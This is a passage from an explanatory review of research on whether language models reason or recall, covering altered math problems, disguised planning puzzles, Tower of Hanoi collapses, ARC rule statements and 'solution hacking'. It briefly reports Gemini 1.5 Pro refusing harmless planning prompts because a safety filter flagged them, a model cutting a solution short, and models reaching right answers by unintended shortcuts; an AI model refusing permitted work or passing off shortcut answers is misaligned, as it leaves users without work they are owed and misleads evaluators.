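Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models. Their analysis did not treat the 50 versions of each problem as independent. Eight models showed a significant change, but for four of them the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

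The remaining causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble calculating rather than choosing the right steps. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns learned in training.

### Irrelevant clauses

Irrelevant clauses cause much larger drops in accuracy. Sampling error cannot explain these drops, which Ivanova and colleagues found to be significant for every model. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

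This error does not look like a recalled answer, since the models used a number that was not in the original problem. They may have learned to use every number in a word problem in the calculation. They may also have followed the conversational norm that people mention facts because they matter. If someone asks how many kiwis there are and adds that five are small, a listener may reasonably wonder whether the small ones count.

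Some of the other clauses are more ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give away three loaves and two muffins. The official answer leaves out the donation, but the word "if" makes it look like part of the calculation.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation. The original clauses were not public, so the experiment used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Before filtering, these clauses caused score drops similar to those in the 2024 study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those 117 clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored at most two points lower than without them, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

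GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points in the original study. Its new result suggests that ambiguous clauses caused most of that drop, rather than an inability to ignore irrelevant facts. But the filter may also have removed irrelevant clauses that were unusually likely to mislead a model, which would make the test too easy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 often differed in which clauses they classified as irrelevant, although the drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that passed Opus's check. With only 117 problems, the test could miss a real drop of a few points.

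Small models still have more trouble. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) reports that irrelevant clauses in Bangla problems lowered accuracy by up to 41 points for ordinary models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and by 14 to 20 points for reasoning models. Ambiguity could explain part of these drops too.

### Small edits that make the old method fail

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models rely on remembered methods. It uses 279 of the hardest competition problems in MATH, each edited in two ways. Both edits change similarly small amounts of text. The original method still solves the simple version, though the answer is different, but it fails on the hard version.

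In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of these give three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle of the three, which happens in only a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

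| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The results for MetaMath 13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, fit the pattern expected from recall of particular problems. It solved 32% of the original problems from the training part of MATH, but only 5% of those from the test part. After the simple edits, it solved 7% and 8% respectively. By contrast, o1-mini did as well after the simple edits as before.

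The drops after hard edits are difficult to interpret because the edits also made the problems harder. Some raised the degree of a polynomial, for example, or used numbers too large for trial and error. A model that reasons would lose points on these problems too. To estimate how many errors came from remembered methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all to problems that the model could solve in an easier version. They blamed memorization for 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If the 40% applied to all of o1-mini's errors, memorization would account for about nine percentage points of lost accuracy. But with only 20 cases, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

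The models also received the original problem with its solution before the altered version, which directly controlled whether the old method was available. The example helped nearly every model with the simple edits. With the hard edits, the large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their errors, but they also failed problems that they had solved without the example. For most models the net gain was below five points. A familiar solution can therefore mislead a model on a similar problem that it can otherwise solve.

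### The Alice in Wonderland problems

A much easier problem produced some of the largest swings in accuracy. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models what they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also their sister.

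Each model answered four versions of the problem with different numbers, at least 30 times per version. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. On average across the four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models did worse, and many never gave a correct answer.

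These swings are far too large to be sampling error, and the numbers are too small to make the arithmetic hard. The models did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are. So they could add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably count her as her brother's sister. The versions also differ in whether they mention the brothers or the sisters first, so the numbers may not be the only cause of the swings.

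Reasoning models did better on average but were still inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on a selection of MATH problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 94% on the MATH selection and 0.3% on the friends problem, which means it was making the same kind of mistake nearly every time. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends problem and two harder variants, and their scores varied little.

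The newest commercial model in the study is o3-mini, from January 2025. Huang and colleagues tested models of about the same age or older, so neither study can show whether the leading models of late 2026 still have these weaknesses.

### Variants that enter the training data

New versions of a problem stop testing for recall once models have trained on them. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that this had happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved the original Alice problem almost every time but often failed a similar one about Alice and Bob that was not yet public. But the model came out in June 2024, only a month after the original problem, so the problem had little time to reach its training data.

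Training can produce the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B gave almost no correct answers to the Alice problem, but after extra training on examples of it, the model answered most versions correctly nearly every time. It still did badly on the problem about Alice and Bob, so it had apparently learned to answer one template rather than to reason about families.

Templates can supply unlimited new numbers, but a model can learn the method for each of the 100 templates in GSM-Symbolic. Keeping a test private gives better protection. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, when they expected grade-school problems to be too easy to be useful. But they had to send the problems to the companies whose models they tested, and could only assume that the companies would not train on them.

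### Missing and contradictory premises

A problem with a missing premise has no answer to recall or calculate, and the right response is to point this out. Researchers can also make a problem unsolvable by adding a premise that contradicts the others, which takes a different kind of check to notice. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so by the definition of validity every answer follows from them, including the original one. A model could therefore derive the original answer by valid steps without using the added premise. Its mistake would be failing to check whether the premises contradict each other.

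*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on competition problems with added contradictions. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small reasoning model, did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and it gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B usually kept reasoning until it reached its output length limit.

One experiment tested whether familiarity makes a contradiction harder to detect. It used 177 problems that Qwen3.5-4B could solve, ranked by how predictable the text was to the model, as a proxy for familiarity. The model detected the contradiction in 23% of its attempts at the most familiar fifth and 39% of its attempts at the least familiar fifth. This fits the idea that a model checks familiar problems less carefully. But the relation was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, among problems of similar length.

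These models have only 4 and 7 billion parameters. Their errors may also come from treating every exam problem as if it has an answer, as with multiple-choice questions whose right option is missing.

### How well people do

Without results from people, it is hard to know what score to expect from a good reasoner. Neither GSM-Symbolic nor MATH-Perturb tested people on the altered problems, and Nezhurina and colleagues did not test their claim that the Alice problem is easy for people.

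*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of language models on 100 medical questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a possible bleed in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, whereas models score above 90% on ordinary medical exams. Five physicians averaged 66% on the same 100 questions, so most of the gap between 52% and a perfect score reflects how hard the questions were. The physicians did not take a matching set of ordinary questions, so the study cannot show whether the misleading patterns hurt the models more than the physicians.

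### Requiring every version to be right

Some tests use group scoring, which gives credit for a problem only if the model gets every version of it right. Jiang and Zhai used it with pairs of wordings in their ordering problems. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, applies a similar rule to problems that a model always solves in their original form. According to Ishraq and colleagues, it counts an answer as robust only if accuracy falls by no more than 10 points on each of seven kinds of rewrite.

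Group scores are usually much lower than ordinary ones, even for a model that does not rely on recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of five versions, and its errors are independent. The chance that it solves all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

The group score would be 90% if the model's errors always fell on the same problems, and 50% if no problem had more than one error. The score therefore depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

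The table compares three hypothetical models with the same average accuracy across an original problem and its four variants. The last model has memorized every original answer but solves each variant only 87.5% of the time, and its errors are independent.

| Model | Original | Each variant | Average | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Always fails the same problems | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
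| Remembers the originals | 100% | 87.5% | 90% | 59% |

The model that remembers the originals and the one that makes independent errors have the same group score, so a low group score alone does not show that a model remembers the originals. The two models differ in the gap between their scores on the original problems and on the variants, which is 12.5 points for the first and zero for the second.

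## Planning puzzles with disguised words and more pieces

The edits in MATH-Perturb that made the old method fail also made the problems harder, but planning puzzles allow cleaner changes. Researchers can keep a puzzle's rules and either rename everything in it or add more pieces. A program can also check every step of the solution instead of only the final answer.

### The same puzzle in other words

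In Blocksworld, a model has to plan how to restack blocks on a table with a hand that holds one block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, includes this puzzle and disguised versions that replace the names with misleading words (Mystery Blocksworld) or random strings. The table shows a slightly shortened problem from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) in the original and Mystery Blocksworld wordings.

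| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange. Red, orange and yellow are on the table. Red, blue and yellow have nothing on top. The hand is empty. | Object b craves object c. Planet a, planet c, planet d. Province a, province b, province d. Harmony. |
| Goal | Orange is on blue. | Object c craves object b. |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange. | Feast b from c. |
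| Step 2 | Put down blue. | Succumb b. |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange. | Attack c. |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue. | Overcome c from b. |

The prompt gives the rules for each action. A model can "attack" an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and there is "harmony". Afterwards those three facts are false and the object is in "pain". This is the renamed rule for picking up a block, which must be on the table with nothing on it while the hand is empty. Each fact and action has exactly one new name, so a plan that works in one version also works in the other once translated. A conventional planning program treats the two versions as the same problem.

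Disguising the words changes only how useful background knowledge is. A model solving the plain version can draw on all the text about blocks and towers in its training data, including solved examples, but in the disguised version it has to work from the stated rules.

A checker program keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. For each action in the plan, it checks that the action's conditions are on the list, then removes the facts the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. It accepts the plan if every action was allowed and the goal is on the final list. Any working plan counts as correct, and a long plan is very unlikely to work by luck.

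### From almost no disguised puzzles to most of them

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems disguised with misleading words and one of 600 disguised with random names. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of plain problems with three to five blocks, but 0.8% of the same problems when their words were disguised.

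The researchers also gave GPT-4 a key that translated each disguised term back into blocks. With the key, GPT-4 solved 10% of the disguised problems, compared with about 35% of the plain ones. A model that could translate the terms and then plan as usual should have scored about the same on both. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) offers more direct evidence of recall. A model with extra training on planning problems solved no disguised ones, and it often answered with the original Blocksworld actions, which the prompt did not mention.

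The misleading words can also cause problems unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts, apparently because its safety filter flagged them as dangerous.

The results changed with OpenAI's o1. Its early version, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. The random-string prompts also had a different format, which may explain part of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%. The model solved 23.6% of 110 larger plain problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps.

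The latest results come from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. Both versions of each task used the same formal notation, so only the names differed. For comparison, they ran Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a 2023 competition, for up to 30 minutes per task.

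| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

A model may still recall a puzzle with random names if it recognizes the structure. In its chains of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight disguised puzzles, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. If its disguised scores depended on recognition, it should have lost more tasks on the puzzles it did not identify. According to Corrêa and colleagues' figures, it lost seven tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it identified and from 141 to 134 on the others. The model could have recognized a puzzle without mentioning it, but there is no sign in these scores that recognition helped.

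### What a drop under disguise shows

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed Blocksworld terms a few at a time. One model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model attempted a plan every time, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules. Renaming didn't change the shortest solutions, so the names must have caused the drop.

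That shows a dependence on familiar words, which is compatible with reasoning. Unfamiliar names make problems harder for people too. The Wason card task is harder for them when its rule is arbitrary, and anyone solving Mystery Blocksworld on paper would have to keep looking up what "harmony" allows. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more on disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens. As with the altered mathematics problems, judging the size of a drop would require scores from people.

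Success on puzzles with disguised words is easier to interpret, because the tasks were new and, as with nonsense-word syllogisms, plausibility doesn't help. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from the bottom up. It could have learned that method from its training text, but it still had to apply the method correctly to new arrangements.

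### More pieces under the same rules

The other control is to make a puzzle larger. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* discs of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one.

The standard solution moves the *n* − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

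*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1,

which gives *M*(*n*) = 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Eight discs take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the same short procedure still works.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers that was widely covered in the press, used this puzzle and three others: checker jumping, river crossing and a version of Blocksworld. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap sides. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

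The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

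They then put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for checker jumping. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this may be because the models had already learned the algorithm, which is a standard programming exercise. The checker-jumping algorithm tried each possible move and backed up when stuck, so a model that followed it still had to search for the solution.

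### Impossible puzzles and output limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake in the river-crossing test. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original study counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the test to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

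Lawsen wrote that the models were scored zero for correctly recognizing that puzzles were impossible, but gave no count of how often this happened. Other evidence suggests it may have been rare. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54.

Lawsen also argued that the models reached limits on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution but not for a 13-disc solution. Lawsen acknowledged that this cannot explain a collapse at eight discs, but argued that models also cut their solutions short before reaching the limit. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete rather than produce an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues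 found that in eight-disc puzzles the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Lawsen's most useful experiment was to ask models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the procedure, but they might have remembered such a well-known program, so the result does not show that they could have worked it out.

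### How small errors add up

Another explanation is that a model knows what to do but occasionally slips. If it makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the chance of a flawless solution with *m* moves is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. With ten discs and 99.9% accuracy per move, that is

0.999<sup>1,023</sup> ≈ 0.36.

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) | 12 discs (4,095 moves) |
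|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

A constant, very low error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse when each new disc doubles the number of moves. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past some threshold. They had made the common assumption that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually and that one matching patterns would collapse. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the same as the one above, implies that a model following the algorithm with rare slips would collapse too.

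But a constant error rate per move does not fit Apple's results either. If the first error comes at about move 50 on average, accuracy per move is about 98%. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle only 53% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. With 12 discs, it sometimes failed before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten discs. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles.

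Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice caused the errors. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a longer solution is more likely to include an unlucky pick. They turned this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight discs. Randomness therefore did not cause the collapse, though a model can still make mistakes without it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution alone by removing the need to plan. At each turn, they told a model which word to look up in a list, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost always right on the first step, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

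Its accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. Models made more errors when there were more wrong totals, but reasoning models did not. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps models could carry out in a single answer. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The researchers argue that the Apple results show the same kind of failure, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong.

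### Reruns with the faults removed

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The large puzzle takes 197 crossings but very little planning. The boat holds four, so one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and every crossing is safe because no actor is ever apart from their agent. There is no such routine with a boat for three. The number of pieces is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

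For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, to rule out output length as the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about eight discs and above, which they took as a sign of limits in the model's reasoning. But solving eight discs takes 255 correct moves in a row, so small errors would still add up even in stages. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar collapse in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 at seven or eight discs.

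*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A single model that couldn't correct its errors would have to make fewer than one error in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing that. The system instead divided the work among many calls to language models. Its success shows that models can supply the individual moves, but not that one model could keep track of the whole sequence.

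Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. Bubeck said that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue", but cited no test and added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The reruns described above all used older models. Corrêa and colleagues provide some indirect support, since one of GPT-5's valid plans in their tests, for a puzzle about elevators, had 1,729 steps. Even with 99.9% accuracy per step, a plan that long would be flawless only 18% of the time. But this was the longest of GPT-5's valid plans and not a typical attempt.

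Kambhampati gave Quanta Magazine a different explanation. In his view, Apple had found the limit on how many steps the models' training let them follow. Newer models can follow more steps, but probably without having learned the underlying algorithm. Higher scores on larger puzzles would fit both explanations. Testing a model on puzzles far larger than those it is likely to have practised would help to distinguish them, provided that the test also measures how often the model slips.

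### Lacking a procedure or failing to carry it out

A model with no procedure for solving these puzzles should fail even when the solution is short, whereas one that makes errors while following a procedure should solve small puzzles, be able to write out the procedure, and fail more often as the solution gets longer.

On the Tower of Hanoi, the models of early 2025 mostly seemed to know the procedure but make mistakes in carrying it out. They solved the puzzle with five discs and could write a program to solve it with fifteen. On river crossing with three pairs, the models seem more likely to have lacked a procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong around the fourth of 11 moves, whereas a model that got each move right 95% of the time would have solved the puzzle more than half the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have had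 little chance to learn how to solve them. A similar "collapse" in accuracy can therefore have different causes in different puzzles.

Whether a slip counts against reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. On the reliability view, a model that breaks down at eight discs has failed. Nwadike and colleagues' definition requires search, so carrying out the known Hanoi procedure is not reasoning, and failing at it is little evidence that a model cannot reason. River crossing with a boat for three, or a disguised puzzle that the model does not recognize, tests search better.

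Models still make errors of execution. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions in groups of four related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and at least one of their tries succeeded in every group. But when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, they passed an average of only 85.8% of the groups. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved reading images, so the result is weaker evidence of how reliably these models carry out long written procedures.

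## Right answers reached by an unintended rule or method

A program can check every step of a planning puzzle, but most benchmarks check only the final answer. To see how models had reached correct answers, one group of researchers asked them to state the rule behind their answers to grid puzzles, and another examined written solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

### Grid puzzles and the rules behind the answers

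The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a simpler set of such puzzles, each about a basic concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

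In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words.

The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. A correct-intended rule fits the examples and uses the concept the puzzle's designer intended. A correct-unintended rule also fits the examples but relies on something else. An incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

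In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-smallest colour number. That rule also fitted the examples, and it happened to give the right answer.

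The table shows the results when the models could also run Python code. The last four columns divide up the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (text) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (text) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
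| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because many people gave unclear rules or none. Excluding those responses raises it to 9%. If all of them relied on unintended or incorrect rules, which is unlikely, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

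Sorting the rules also took judgement. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on 85% of them on average. In three runs on the same 48 test grids, a model's rule fell into the same class every time for only about 55% of the grids, although the overall share of rules in each class hardly changed. The figures therefore describe how often a model gives each kind of rule overall, not which kind it will consistently give for a particular puzzle.

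The rule a model states may not be the one it used, but in more than 90% of cases the stated rule matched the grid the model produced.

### The same puzzles as images

The models were much less accurate when they were given the puzzles as images instead of text. Without Python, o3 solved 77.1% of the text puzzles and 5.6% of the image puzzles. When it could use Python to analyse the images, it solved 29.2% of the image puzzles.

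The rules did not worsen as much as the answers did. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles, whether or not its grid was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. Many errors came from misreading the image, such as getting the grid size wrong.

On the text puzzles, o3 solved 75.6% but stated the intended rule for about 57%. Accuracy was therefore about 18 percentage points too high as a measure of how often o3 found the intended rule. On the image puzzles, it was about 11 points too low.

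The difference in format also affects the comparison with people, who saw coloured grids and so could not have used the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might find some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

To test how much GPT-5.2, a newer model, depended on the digits in ARC puzzles, the researchers replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "?". Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The rules of the puzzles were unchanged, so the model depended partly on the usual notation. But the drop does not prove that it was using the order of the numbers. Its training may have included ARC puzzles written in digits, or rows of punctuation may be harder for it to process.

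### Why a few examples fit several rules

A few examples never determine a rule by themselves. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each term is double the one before, but with 14 if the *n*th term is *n*² − *n* + 2. More terms would rule out at least one of these formulas, but other formulas would still fit.

No answer to a grid puzzle follows validly from the examples alone. If a rule fits the examples, then the same rule with "except on the test grid, where the answer is all blue" added fits them equally well and gives a different answer. The solver also has to assume something about which rules are likely.

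Chollet assumes that a simple rule built from basic ideas, such as objects, counting and shapes, is better than a complicated one. This is a reasonable way to choose between rules, and it counts against the one that sorted shapes by size and colour number. But what seems simple depends on how the solver sees the puzzle. A model reading digits has a reason to put the colours in numerical order that someone looking at the colours doesn't have.

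An unintended rule is different from a mistake in logic, and Beger and colleagues do not consider such rules incorrect. The 6.3% of o3's correct grids that came with an incorrect rule are clearer failures, because those rules contradict the examples.

Benchmark designers can reduce the ambiguity. *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark in which models infer altered rules of arithmetic, points out that fewer rules fit all the examples when there are more of them. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes examples constructed so that only one concept fits, though this can only mean one of the concepts the designers considered, since exceptions like "all blue" are always possible.

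A solver could lose points for using a rule that fits the examples as well as the intended one, but this seems to be rare among people. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that reproduced people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They succeeded for about half of the answers. Of these, only 1.7% came from a rule that fitted every example, 20.9% came from a rule that fitted some of them, and most of the rest came from a rule that fitted none. But the search started from the intended rule and changed a few lines, so it could have missed very different rules.

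### Testing the rule on more grids

Someone who has found a puzzle's intended rule should be able to apply it to new grids, while an unintended rule will eventually give a wrong answer. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the eight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

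A single correct grid is therefore weak evidence that this model could apply the rule reliably. But the 23% does not show that it had the wrong rule in the other puzzles, because occasional errors also lower group scores. A model that always found the right rule but made independent errors on 10% of the grids would solve all ten in only about 35% of the puzzles.

The number of examples also mattered. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it solved all ten in 58%. The extra examples would have ruled out many wrong rules, though they also gave the network more training data.

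Another approach is to ask a model to use the rule in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five tasks for each ARC rule: writing it as a program, recognizing examples that broke it, making a new example, repairing a faulty one and working backwards from an output. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary accuracy.

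Some of this drop comes from requiring five successes. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five tests, and it failed at least one of the five in 25.5% of trials. When they repeated a single test five times instead, it failed at least once in 20.2% of trials. Most of the failures on these puzzles could therefore be ordinary inconsistency, with a smaller part due to using the rule in different ways.

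In other cases, models failed to use a rule they had stated correctly. When a model wrote a correct program but got one of the other tests wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time.

### Solution hacking

In a written solution, the method is visible as well as the answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term "solution hacking" for reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning the problem was designed to test. A method can differ from the official solution without being a hack, as long as experts would accept it. The definition has three tests:

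1. The shortcut replaces an essential step, and not just some incidental calculation.
2. It avoids the ability that the problem was designed to test, instead of using that ability in another way.
3. The reasoning does not establish the answer independently. It may show only that the answer fits some of the conditions.

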